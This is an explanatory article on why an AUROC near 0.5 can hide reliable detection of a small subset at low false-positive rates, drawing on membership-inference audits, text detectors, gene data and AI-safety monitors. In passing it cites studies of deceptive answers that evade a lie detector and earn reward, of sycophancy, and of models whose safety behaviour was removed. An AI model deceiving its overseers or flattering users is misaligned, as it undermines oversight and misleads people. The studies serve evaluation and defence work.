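# Chance-Level AUROC That Hides Separability at Low False-Positive Rates

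## What AUROC measures and what a chance-level value is taken to show

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often written AUC) is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier ranks members of one class above members of another. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

A classifier with an AUROC near 0.5 can still flag a small share of cases almost without error. Researchers often take such a value as proof that the classifier has learned nothing, or that nobody could tell the two classes apart, but it doesn't establish either. This misreading could lead an auditor to clear a model that leaks private data, or a developer to discard a monitor that reliably catches some cases.

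### Scores, thresholds and the curve

A binary classifier sorts items into positives, the items to detect (such as machine-written essays), and negatives, the items that should not be flagged (such as essays by students). Most classifiers give each item a numerical score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be positive. The user picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it.

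At a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives above it. An FPR that the user fixes in advance is usually written α. The ROC curve plots TPR (vertical axis) against FPR (horizontal axis) as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. Both rates rise from 0, when no item exceeds the threshold, to 1, when every item does. AUROC, written *A*, is the area under this curve.

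Two further measures are calculated at a single threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and the share of negatives that the classifier correctly does not flag, or (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. It equals 0.5 whenever TPR and FPR are equal. Lift is TPR divided by FPR. A lift of 1 means that the classifier flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so a flag carries no information. Medical statisticians call this ratio the positive likelihood ratio. Lift also has other meanings. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on a model that reads radiology images, uses it for average precision (another summary of ranking quality) divided by the share of positives in the data.

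### Counting pairs by hand

If four positives have scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and four negatives have scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, there are sixteen pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, the one at 0.6 outscores the negatives at 0.5 and 0.2, and the ones at 0.4 and 0.3 each outscore only the negative at 0.2. The positive scores higher in 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the 16 pairs, so *A* = 0.5.

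A tie counts as half a win, which amounts to breaking ties at random, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains. If the negative at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, it would have tied with a positive, and *A* would have been 8.5 / 16, or about 0.53.

The same eight items give an ROC curve. As the threshold drops past each item in turn, a positive moves the curve up by a quarter and a negative moves it right by a quarter.

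| Lowest score flagged | Class of that item | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 0.25 | 0 | 0.625 | no finite value |
| 0.8 | negative | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | negative | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | negative | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | positive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | positive | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.33 |
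| 0.2 | negative | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The curve starts at the bottom left corner and goes up one step, right two, up one, right one, up two, and right one to the top right corner. Each step to the right represents one negative, so the area under the curve consists of four columns, one per negative. Each column's height is the share of positives that outscore that negative, so the heights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.5, the same as the pair count gave. The two methods always agree because averaging the columns is another way of counting the pairs.

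*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) interprets the area under the ROC curve of a medical test as the probability that a random diseased subject looks more suspicious than a random healthy one. The Wilcoxon statistic, which comes from an older rank test, estimates the same probability. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that the area equals this probability when scores are continuous.

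*A* depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave *A* unchanged but could push every item below a fixed threshold. In *MIRROR*, the score for an enlarged heart has an AUROC of 0.83, yet none of 12,000 test studies exceeds the default score threshold of 0.5, which is unrelated to the chance-level AUROC of 0.5.

### Why 0.5 counts as chance

If scores are assigned at random, regardless of the item, any threshold catches the same share of positives as of negatives, apart from sampling noise. TPR then equals FPR at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. *LxCIM* (2025) gives this argument in its definition of the random classifier.

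A diagonal ROC curve has an area of 0.5, but so do many other curves, so an AUROC of 0.5 does not show that the curve is diagonal. In the toy example, the curve starts above the diagonal, dips below it and ends above it again, and the area gained above the diagonal equals the area lost below it. The example shows that such a curve is mathematically possible, but eight items cannot prove that a real score behaves this way, since half of all random orderings of them would also put a positive at the top.

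Values well below 0.5 are also informative, because they mean that the ranking is backwards and that reversing it gives 1 − *A*. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in membership inference, the task of deciding from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. One method, ReCaLL, scored 0.10 on a set of school mathematics problems, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.90. The method relies on the assumption that unfamiliar text placed before a training record will disturb the model's predictions, but these problems share so rigid a format that the extra text served as a worked example and improved the predictions.

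### Three claims that lean on a value of 0.5

Authors who report a chance-level AUROC may have any of three statements in mind:

- The score ranks at random on average, so that a random positive outscores a random negative half the time.
- The score is useless at every threshold.
- No classifier could separate the two classes.

Each statement implies the ones above it. If the two classes are identical in everything that a classifier could observe, every score has a diagonal curve, and every diagonal curve has an area of 0.5. The reverse does not hold. By definition, an AUROC of 0.5 shows only that the ranking is random on average. It can't show that the score is useless at every threshold, because that would require TPR to equal FPR along the whole curve. The statement about all classifiers concerns the data, while an AUROC describes one score. A classifier can fail because it ignores the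 feature that matters or because it had too few examples to learn from.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares how well different scores distinguish ordinary language models from "abliterated" ones, whose safety behaviour has been removed. For medium-sized models, a score for bizarre behaviour had an AUROC of 0.54, and the paper concludes that this score does not separate the two groups. A score for how concerning the behaviour was had an AUROC of 1.00 on the same contrast. With ten cases per group, the 95% interval around the 0.54 ran from 0.35 to about 0.73, so the result is compatible with chance-level ranking but also with ranking that is better or worse than chance.

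The membership-inference data of Shi and colleagues contain a similar gap. They wanted training texts and unused texts that did not differ in vocabulary, and they checked this with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words, ignores their order and does not use the language model. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of 0.50 in all nine domains, including 0.52 on the school mathematics problems, and they took this as confirmation that the sets are lexically well aligned. Yet a simple score called Zlib, which compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far a compression program can shrink it, reached 0.89 on those problems with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.99 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Zlib uses the language model, so the vocabulary may well be matched despite these scores. But an AUROC of 0.52 for one classifier does not limit how well another can separate the sets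 with more information.

### Who relies on chance-level results

According to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), membership inference is by far the most common technique for auditing how much a model reveals about its training data, and software libraries of these attacks underlie most privacy analysis of models in production. Auditors who want a single number to summarize the attacks' performance may conclude from a chance-level result that the model is private.

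In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on Pythia language models of five sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. No attack had an AUROC significantly above 0.5 at any size. They describe this as limited success but do not call the models safe, noting that attacks may still work on subsets such as GitHub documents and that other researchers have succeeded with stronger attacks that use far more compute. One attack, MoPe, had an AUROC of 0.487 on the smallest model, slightly worse than guessing, but at an FPR of 1% it identified 2.5% of the training texts, a lift of 2.5. This is one result out of thirty and the advantage shrank on larger models, so luck may explain some of it.

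Wang and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, also use chance-level AUROCs to check their data. Before testing the attacks, Wang and colleagues trained text classifiers with no access to the model, found AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505, and concluded that such classifiers "get no signal" on their data. A low value is desirable in this check because it suggests that the two sets of texts are a fair test bed.

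Tests of whether generated text passes for human writing use the same logic, often with people as the classifiers. A judge who answers only yes or no gives a single ROC point instead of a curve. If ties count as half, the AUROC of these answers equals their balanced accuracy, so these studies' results can be put on the same scale as those of the others.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland in which judges made 178 assessments over 36 games. They were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, and the model passed under the preregistered criterion. The paper adds that one cannot tell from such a result whether the imitation was skilful or the judges were poor. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts marked counselling transcripts as AI-generated 57% of the time for one language model,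 60% for another and 51% for human therapists. The balanced accuracies for the two models are therefore about 0.53 and 0.55.

The counselling paper calls the replies "almost indistinguishable" from human ones because d-prime, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, was below 1. That limit is generous, since a d-prime of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 if both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread. The observed rates are much closer to chance than the limit requires, but the two experts also agreed poorly with each other, so their results are a poor guide to how well other judges could do.

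*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human judge with a trained text classifier and took accuracy close to 50% as a sign of successful mimicry. On AI-written social-media replies, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time at first, and 70–80% of the time after the researchers optimised the replies. Some of the models that were hardest to detect also differed from human writers on the largest number of topics and emotions, so a lower detection rate did not guarantee similar language.

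In AI safety, the positives are usually harmful or dishonest outputs. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) judges monitors by the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a benign one, with 0.5 as chance. It also reports the share of harmful prompts caught when the monitor flags as many benign prompts as the monitored model refuses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) applies AUROC to reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. Here AUROC measures how often a deceptive answer that escaped a lie detector earns more reward than an honest one. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither kind tends to earn more reward.

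Some papers draw conclusions about a whole family of methods from one weak classifier. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and trained small DistilBERT classifiers to test whether the data were separable. Eleven of the twelve AUROCs lay between 0.41 and 0.72. The paper interprets the generally low scores as a sign of "low signal for purely modeling based approaches" to reducing sycophancy. The classifiers could read at most 512 tokens, so the results are much stronger evidence about DistilBERT on these data than about what a larger model could find.

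### Equal weight for every false-positive rate

AUROC is the average height of the ROC curve, with all false-positive rates (FPRs) weighted equally: *A* = ∫₀¹ TPR(α) dα, where TPR(α) is the true-positive rate at the threshold whose FPR is α. TPR cannot exceed 1, so FPRs from 0 to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC. For a random score, that range contributes 0.00005 of a total area of 0.5, while FPRs above 50% contribute 0.375, or three quarters.

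AUROC averages over all false-positive rates (FPRs), including rates such as 50% that few users would accept. Carlini and colleagues object to it because it includes error rates that are irrelevant to a practical attack. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) also notes that two detectors of machine-written text can have similar AUROCs while one does better at low FPRs. A partial AUC covers only a chosen range of FPRs, so it can leave out the irrelevant ones.

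Sampling error makes the small contribution of false-positive rates from 0 to 1% even harder to see. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the standard error of each AUROC was about 0.013, which is larger than the maximum of 0.01 that this range can contribute.

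## How an average at chance can hide a reliable subset

At least three mechanisms can leave AUROC at about 0.5 even when a score reliably identifies some positives. In dilution, a small share of the positives ranks above the negatives, but most positives score like negatives. In cancellation, some positives rank above the negatives and others rank below them. In pooling, the score separates the classes within each of several groups, but the groups have different baselines, so no single threshold works for all of them.

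### Dilution

Suppose that a share *s* of the positives scores above every negative, and that the other positives have the same distribution of scores as the negatives. Any threshold within the range of the negatives then catches all of the separable positives, plus a share of the others equal to the FPR:

TPR = *s* + (1 − *s*) · FPR

The ROC curve is a straight line that starts at height *s* on the vertical axis and ends in the top right corner. A separable positive wins every pair against a negative and any other positive wins half of its pairs, so the area is

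*A* = *s* · 1 + (1 − *s*) · 0.5 = 0.5 + *s*/2

If *s* is 1%, AUROC is 0.505, but at an FPR of 0.1%, TPR is 1.1%, a lift of 11. In an evaluation with 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, a threshold that flags 10 negatives would flag about 110 positives, and a slightly higher threshold would flag the 100 separable positives and no negatives. Lift falls quickly as the threshold drops, to 2 at an FPR of 1% and 1.09 at an FPR of 10%.

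With 1,000 items in each class, an AUROC of 0.505 is hard to distinguish from chance. Yet about ten positives would score above every negative, and a random ordering would place ten or more positives ahead of the first negative only about once in a thousand tries.

Carlini and colleagues use a thought experiment to criticise average measures of membership inference. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about every user. The two attacks have the same overall accuracy, since 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.5 = 50.05%. But among 100,000 users, attack A determines with certainty whether each of 100 people is a member, while attack B can't do this for anyone. If B is equally accurate on members and non-members, it flags 50.05% of members and 49.95% of non-members, a lift of about 1.002.

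They give an AUC of about 51% for attack A, which is too high. If A confidently identifies 0.1% of members, the formula above gives 0.5 + 0.001/2 = 0.5005, or 50.05%. Even if A also recognises the non-members among its known users, the AUC is only about 50.1%. A would have to identify 2% of members to reach 51% by identifying members alone. The correction strengthens their argument because it puts a highly damaging attack even closer to chance.

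AUROC also does not show which end of the ranking holds the information. If 1% of the negatives scored below every positive and all other items looked alike, AUROC would again be 0.505. Such a score could clear a few negatives with certainty, but it would be nearly useless for flagging positives, because its lift at an FPR of 0.1% would be 1.01.

#### When the separable share is only partly separable

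Real scores rarely place a subset above every negative. Carlini and colleagues re-implemented an attack by Long and colleagues that selects the 10% of images least similar to any other image in the data and makes no confident guesses about the rest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its balanced accuracy was 53.5%, but it caught 2.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, a lift of 22. Its TPR rounded to zero at an FPR of 0.001%, whereas under pure dilution it would have stayed above 2% at every FPR below 0.1%. Some non-members must therefore have scored as high as the highest-scoring members.

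Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, describe a statistical model that fits this situation. In a large set of scores, a fraction 1 − ε follows a standard normal distribution and a small fraction ε follows a normal distribution with the same spread but a higher mean, τ. They developed the model for problems such as finding the few genes that differ between two groups of patients. It models dilution if the negatives follow the standard normal distribution and the positives follow the mixture. AUROC is then (1 − ε)/2 + ε · Φ(τ/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With ε = 1%, the results are as follows.

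| Shift τ of the separable 1% (standard deviations) | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Lift at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.504 | 1.4% | 0.24% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 1.7% | 0.56% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 1.9% | 0.92% | 9.2 |
| complete separation | 0.505 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 11 |

AUROC barely changes from the top row to the bottom, while lift at an FPR of 0.1% more than quadruples.

A difference between two populations can also be easy to prove even when few individuals are identifiable. Donoho and Jin simulated sets of a million scores in which 0.1% were shifted up by two standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5004. Their test, which looks for an excess of high scores in the tail, clearly distinguished these sets from sets with no shifted scores. But about seven in eight of the scores above a threshold that only 0.1% of unshifted scores exceed would be unshifted.

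Psychologists use a similar model to study recognition memory. Participants see some items and later judge which items in a longer list are old. In the dual-process model, a participant either recollects an old item or relies on a vaguer sense of familiarity. *Object memory is multisensory* estimates recollection from the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of zero, which is the height where the ROC curve meets the vertical axis. This height corresponds to *s*. If familiarity carried no information, the rest of the curve would be the straight line of dilution.

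*Memory's double take* notes that models in which memory either succeeds or fails completely produce only straight ROC curves. These models could not account for its working-memory data, which a mixture of recollection and familiarity fitted well. A straight line may also fail to fit a classifier's ROC curve. It is the simplest assumption about the positives outside the reliable subset, but those positives may carry some weak information.

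### Cancellation

Dilution always leaves AUROC slightly above 0.5, but cancellation can produce exactly 0.5 with a much larger tail. Suppose negatives and positives are both normally distributed with mean 0, with standard deviation 1 for negatives and 2 for positives. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is symmetric around zero, so the positive scores higher half the time and *A* = 0.5.

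In the upper tail, the score separates the classes much better than chance. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for negatives but only 1.16 for positives, so 12.2% of positives exceed it. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09, and 6.1% of positives exceed it. The last column of the table below uses distance from zero as the score instead, which treats −3 and 3 alike.

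| FPR | TPR, original score | Lift, original score | TPR, distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 61 | 10.0% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 12.2 | 19.8% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 2.6 | 41.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 73.6% |
| 90% | 73.9% | 0.82 | 95.0% |
| 99% | 87.8% | 0.89 | 99.5% |

The original curve lies above the diagonal up to an FPR of 50% and below it from there to the top right corner. It gains an area of about 0.051 on the left and loses the same amount on the right. The loss comes from positives with very low scores, which rank below nearly all negatives. Scoring by distance from zero moves these positives to the top and raises AUROC to (2/π) · arctan 2, or about 0.70. It also raises TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 6.1% to 10.0%, because the new score uses both tails.

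This behaviour does not depend on the particular numbers. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) proves that, for two normal distributions, AUROC exceeds 0.5 if and only if positives have the higher mean, so a difference in spread alone does not affect it. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) extends the point to scores that combine several measurements. If both classes are normal with the same means, every weighted sum of the measurements has an AUROC of 0.5, and searching for better weights cannot raise it. A researcher who tries many such sums and always gets 0.5 can conclude that the means are equal, but the spreads may still differ.

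TPR at a low FPR depends heavily on which class has the wider spread. If negatives had a standard deviation of 2 and positives a standard deviation of 1, AUROC would still be 0.5, but an FPR of 1% would require a threshold of 4.65, which almost no positive would exceed. Scoring by closeness to zero would again raise AUROC to about 0.70, but TPR at an FPR of 1% would be only 2%, because even at zero, the density of positives is only twice that of negatives. Two rescored classifiers with the same AUROC can therefore differ tenfold in TPR at an FPR of 1%.

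#### Equal shares at the top and the bottom

The discrete version of cancellation resembles dilution. Suppose that 1% of positives score above every negative, another 1% score below every negative, and the remaining 98% have the same score distribution as the negatives. The top positives outscore all the negatives, the bottom ones outscore none, and the rest outscore half on average, so *A* = 0.01 + 0.98/2 = 0.5. At an FPR of 0.1%, TPR is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.001, or 1.1%, almost the same as in the dilution example. The bottom positives cancel the small excess over 0.5 in AUROC but leave the top tail unchanged.

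If the shares are unequal, with *a* at the top and *b* at the bottom, AUROC is 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. It falls below 0.5 if the bottom share is larger, even though the top share remains perfectly detectable. Reversing the ranking would then raise AUROC, but the user would flag a different subset.

#### Cancellation in gene data

Genetics offers real examples, because a disease may have subtypes that push a gene's activity in opposite directions. Parodi, Pistoia and Muselli (2008), in *Not proper ROC curves as new tool*, compared 14 samples of normal B cells, a type of immune cell, with 20 samples of cancerous ones. They deliberately combined two diseases in the cancer class, 9 follicular lymphomas and 11 chronic lymphocytic leukaemias. To find genes whose activity differed in any way between the classes, they measured the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal, counting it as positive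 whether the curve was above or below it, so the total is 0 only if the curve follows the diagonal.

The method selected 1,607 of 4,026 genes, an estimated 15% of which were false discoveries. Of these, 16 had ROC curves that crossed the diagonal strongly enough to pass a further test, and standard selection by AUROC or by a comparison of means missed all 16. For 13 of the 16, the high and low values matched known subclasses almost perfectly. The clearest case was the gene for the immunoglobulin J chain, part of some antibodies. Its activity was high in all the lymphomas and low in all the leukaemias except one, with normal cells in between. All three separate measurements of this gene in the data showed the same pattern, which makes a statistical accident less likely.

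Silva-Fortes, Turkman and Sousa (2012), in *Arrow plot*, reanalysed these data with two measures for each gene, AUROC and the overlap between the two distributions. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions coincide, and 0 means that they have no values in common. Two of the measurements of the J-chain gene had AUROCs of 0.529 and 0.475, with overlaps of 0.43 and 0.48. The CLK3 kinase gene had an AUROC of 0.500 and an overlap of 0.495. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would have discarded this gene as uninformative, although about half of each distribution lay outside the other.

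With 14 normal samples, the smallest FPR above zero is 1 in 14, or about 7%, so these data cannot be used to measure detection at an FPR of 1%. The overlap is also estimated from very few samples, and Silva-Fortes and colleagues searched thousands of genes for low overlap, using cut-offs they call arbitrary. The match with known subclasses is better evidence that the cancellation is real.

The area between the curve and the diagonal also works best on large effects. Deviations above and below the diagonal cannot cancel in this measure, but a small subset still adds little to the area. The area was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the 16 genes and would be 0.10 for the two normal distributions above. For equal shares of 1% at the top and bottom, it would be only 0.005, which is too small to detect without very large samples.

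### Pooling

A shared threshold can perform badly even when the score perfectly separates positives from negatives within every group. Suppose a score measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and the positives are texts from the model's training data. Contracts are more predictable than poems, whether or not the model trained on them. Positive poems score 2, negative poems score 1, positive contracts score 4, and negative contracts score 3. There are 1,000 positives (800 poems and 200 contracts) and 1,000 negatives (375 poems and 625 contracts).

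| Lowest score flagged | Items with that score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 positive contracts | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 625 negative contracts | 20% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 800 positive poems | 100% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 375 negative poems | 100% | 100% |

The 200 positive contracts outscore all 1,000 negatives, but the 800 positive poems outscore only the 375 negative poems. The positive therefore scores higher in 200,000 + 300,000 of the million pairs, so *A* = 0.5. A single threshold can catch at most 200 positives without a false alarm. Separate thresholds of 2 for poems and 4 for contracts catch all 1,000, also without a false alarm.

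The pooled curve has a reliable tail here only because some positives belong to the high-scoring group. If all 1,000 positives were poems, and the negatives were 500 poems and 500 contracts, AUROC would still be 0.5, but no single threshold with an FPR below 50% would catch any positives. A threshold applied only to poems would catch every positive with no false alarms. Pooling can therefore hide separability from low-FPR measures as well as from AUROC.

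In both examples, negatives are more common in the high-scoring group, which helps lower AUROC. With enough groups, AUROC can be close to chance even if positives and negatives have the same mix of groups. If *k* equally large groups have scores that don't overlap, and every positive scores above every negative within each group, a random positive and negative come from the same group with probability 1/*k*. Otherwise, the positive scores higher half the time, so *A* = 0.5 + 1/(2*k*). Two groups give 0.75 and a hundred give 0.505, the same value as in the dilution example, although a separate threshold for each group would detect every positive without false positives.

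Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, explain that using the same threshold for every group in a medical test produces a different FPR and TPR in each group. The pooled FPR is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by each group's share of the negatives, and the pooled TPR is the average of their TPRs, weighted by each group's share of the positives. Their alternative, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, sets a separate threshold in each group so that every group has the same FPR, and then averages the TPRs.

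They illustrate the difference with normally distributed scores that rise with a background variable such as age. At any given age, positives score 0.25 higher on average than negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each class, which implies an AUROC of 0.72. If both classes have the same age distribution, pooling all ages lowers the AUROC to about 0.70. If the background variable is on average 0.4 higher in negatives, the pooled AUROC is about 0.38, and if it is 0.4 higher in positives, about 0.91. If it is 0.25 higher in negatives, it exactly offsets the real signal and the pooled AUROC is 0.5.

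*ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for calculating pooled, group-specific and adjusted curves, also notes that the best threshold may differ between groups even if a test is equally accurate in all of them. Conclusions from the pooled curve may then be misleading, and researchers who check only whether accuracy varies between groups may not suspect a problem.

#### Groups that the evaluation creates

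Pooling can also happen when researchers test a classifier by cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts called folds and train a separate classifier for each fold on the remaining data. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, point out that software may then either average the AUROCs of the folds or merge all the scores into a single ranking, and that these two methods are incompatible. Merging assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same in every fold, which may not be true of separately trained classifiers.

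In an example from Forman and Scholz, four classifiers sorted news texts by topic. Two gave scores on roughly the same scale, but the other two gave scores far from that scale, and the AUROC of the merged scores was only 0.80. That is well above chance, so the example shows that merging can lower the AUROC, but not that it can lower it to 0.5 in practice. Forman and Scholz also found that one version of WEKA, a widely used machine-learning program, merged the scores in one of its interfaces and averaged the AUROCs of the folds in another.

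#### A baseline for every item

In membership inference, every record can be its own group. A model may predict an easy image well without having trained on it, and a difficult image badly even after training on it. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the errors on individual images between models that had trained on them and models that had not. For some images, the two ranges of error were clearly separate, but the ranges differed from image to image. A single error threshold can therefore misclassify difficult members and easy non-members. Attacks can avoid this by adjusting each record's score for its difficulty.

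#### Pooling can create a signal too

A pooled AUROC above 0.5 does not prove separability within groups. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an artificial example in which one map coordinate predicts where points occur with an AUROC of about 0.7 over the whole region, but about 0.5 within each of two subregions. The coordinate is predictive over the whole region only because it indicates which subregion a location is in, and one subregion contains more points. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

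### Telling the mechanisms apart

A good first step is to plot separate histograms of the scores for positives and negatives. Under dilution, the two histograms coincide except for a small excess of positives at the right-hand end. Under cancellation, the class with the wider distribution is in excess at both ends. The histogram of positives may have one broad peak or two peaks. Silva-Fortes and colleagues look for extra peaks after finding a gene with an AUROC near 0.5 and a low overlap, because two peaks suggest hidden subclasses, while a single broad peak may reflect only greater variability.

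On an ROC plot, pure dilution appears as a straight line that starts above the origin and never dips below the diagonal, while cancellation appears as a curve that crosses the diagonal. If the curve starts above the diagonal, the highest scores are useful for flagging positives. If it starts below, the highest scores mostly belong to negatives, and any useful range of scores must lie elsewhere. A reliable share of 1% is difficult to see in either kind of plot on an ordinary scale, so the highest-scoring items are worth counting separately.

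Pooling does not produce a distinctive ROC curve. The pooled curve for poems and contracts crosses the diagonal, as a cancellation curve does, and the curve for a hundred groups climbs along the diagonal in tiny steps. Only a breakdown by group can identify pooling. If pooling were the cause, the histograms of the two classes would be separated within each group, and both would shift from one group to the next.

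The three mechanisms also differ in whether a new way of scoring the same items would help:

- **Dilution:** No function of the original score can separate the remaining positives, because their scores have the same distribution as the negatives' scores. A better result requires new information, such as another measurement of each item. The existing score can still serve to flag its small reliable subset.
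- **Cancellation:** A score that treats both extremes as suspicious can recover the lost positives. The general method is to score each item by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable its original score is for a positive than for a negative. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result that Carlini and colleagues use to design their own attack, flagging the items with the highest likelihood ratios gives the best TPR at any fixed FPR. For the two normal distributions with equal means, this ratio rises with distance from zero, so distance gives the same ranking.
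- **Pooling:** The user can compare each item only with negatives from its own group. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez use the share of those negatives that score at least as high as the item, so a small value is suspicious in any group. In the example of poems and contracts, simply subtracting 2 from every contract's score would raise AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

Rescoring to undo cancellation requires data separate from the final evaluation data. Otherwise a researcher could try many transformations on the same items and keep one that places a few positives at the top by chance. Parodi and colleagues found in simulations that their test for curves that cross the diagonal had low statistical power, so a small study may miss real cancellation.

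A user can correct for pooling only if they know an item's group before knowing its class. Text type meets this condition, but the cancer subtypes in the gene data do not, since a doctor who knew that a sample was a lymphoma would already have the diagnosis. Each group also needs enough negatives to set its threshold, because with fewer than 1,000, even one false alarm puts the measured FPR above 0.1%.

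## How much detection a given AUROC leaves possible

In the examples above, a score with an AUROC of 0.505 caught 1.1% of positives at an FPR of 0.1%, and a score with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 caught 6.1%. The highest TPR that a given AUROC permits depends on whether the score ranks items in the right order, with the most suspicious at the top. If the order may be wrong, a score with an AUROC of 0.5 can catch up to about half of all positives with almost no false alarms, but if the order is right, it can do no better than chance at any FPR.

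### The ceiling for any score

Suppose a score has a TPR of *T* at an FPR of α. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged items, so the ROC curve never falls. From α to the right edge of the plot it stays at height *T* or above, and the area under that stretch is at least *T* · (1 − α). Therefore

*A* ≥ *T* · (1 − α), or *T* ≤ *A* / (1 − α).

At *A* = 0.5, the highest possible true-positive rate is 50.05% at an FPR of 0.1% and 50.5% at an FPR of 1%. A score comes very close to these limits if it ranks half of the positives above every negative and the other half below every negative. Its AUROC is *A* = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, yet a threshold just above the negatives catches 50% of positives with no false alarms. The ROC curve goes straight up to 0.5, runs flat to the right edge and then goes straight up to 1. This is the most extreme form of cancellation. To reach 50.05% at an FPR of 0.1%,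 the score would have to use the permitted false alarms by ranking 0.1% of negatives first, then 50.05% of positives, then the other negatives, and the remaining positives last.

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that any curve from the bottom left corner to the top right corner that never falls is the ROC curve of some score. Lowering the ceiling on detection at a given AUROC therefore requires an assumption about the curve's shape.

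*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* gives the same inequality and adds an upper limit on the area, 1 − α · (1 − *T*). For example, a score with a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 25% can have any AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. Rearranging the upper limit gives a minimum TPR, *T* ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*)/α. At an FPR of 0.1%, this minimum is above zero only if *A* exceeds 0.999, so even a score with an AUROC of 0.99 may detect nothing at that FPR.

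AUROC guarantees a minimum lift (TPR divided by FPR) at some threshold. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) proves that if *A* is at least *C*/2, TPR is at least *C* times FPR somewhere on the curve. But *A* cannot exceed 1, so this argument never guarantees a lift above 2, and at *A* = 0.5 it guarantees only a lift of 1, which any score achieves by flagging everything. The paper also notes that this threshold may be degenerate if the curve is irregular.

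### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best curve

For a given AUROC, the ceiling on TPR is lower for scores that rank items by their likelihood ratio, because flagging the items with the highest ratios gives the best TPR at any FPR (the Neyman–Pearson lemma mentioned above).

A score with three possible values shows how this works.

| Score | Share of negatives | Share of positives | Likelihood ratio |
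|---|---|---|---|
| high | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| middle | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| low | 10% | 30% | 3 |

Suppose the user accepts an FPR of 20%. If they work down from the highest scores, they flag all the high scores and a random eighth of the middle ones. That eighth adds 10% of the negatives and 5% of the positives, for a TPR of 35%. Flagging the low scores instead of that eighth would also add 10% of the negatives, but 30% of the positives, for a TPR of 60%.

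The general proof uses the same exchange. It compares the likelihood-ratio rule, which flags every item whose ratio exceeds a cut-off *k*, with any other rule that has the same FPR. Because the FPRs are equal, the items that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags contain the same share of the negatives, δ, as the items that only the other rule flags. The items that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags all have ratios above *k*, so they contain at least *k*δ of the positives. The items that only the other rule flags all have ratios of *k* or less, so they contain at most *k*δ. The other rule therefore cannot catch more positives.

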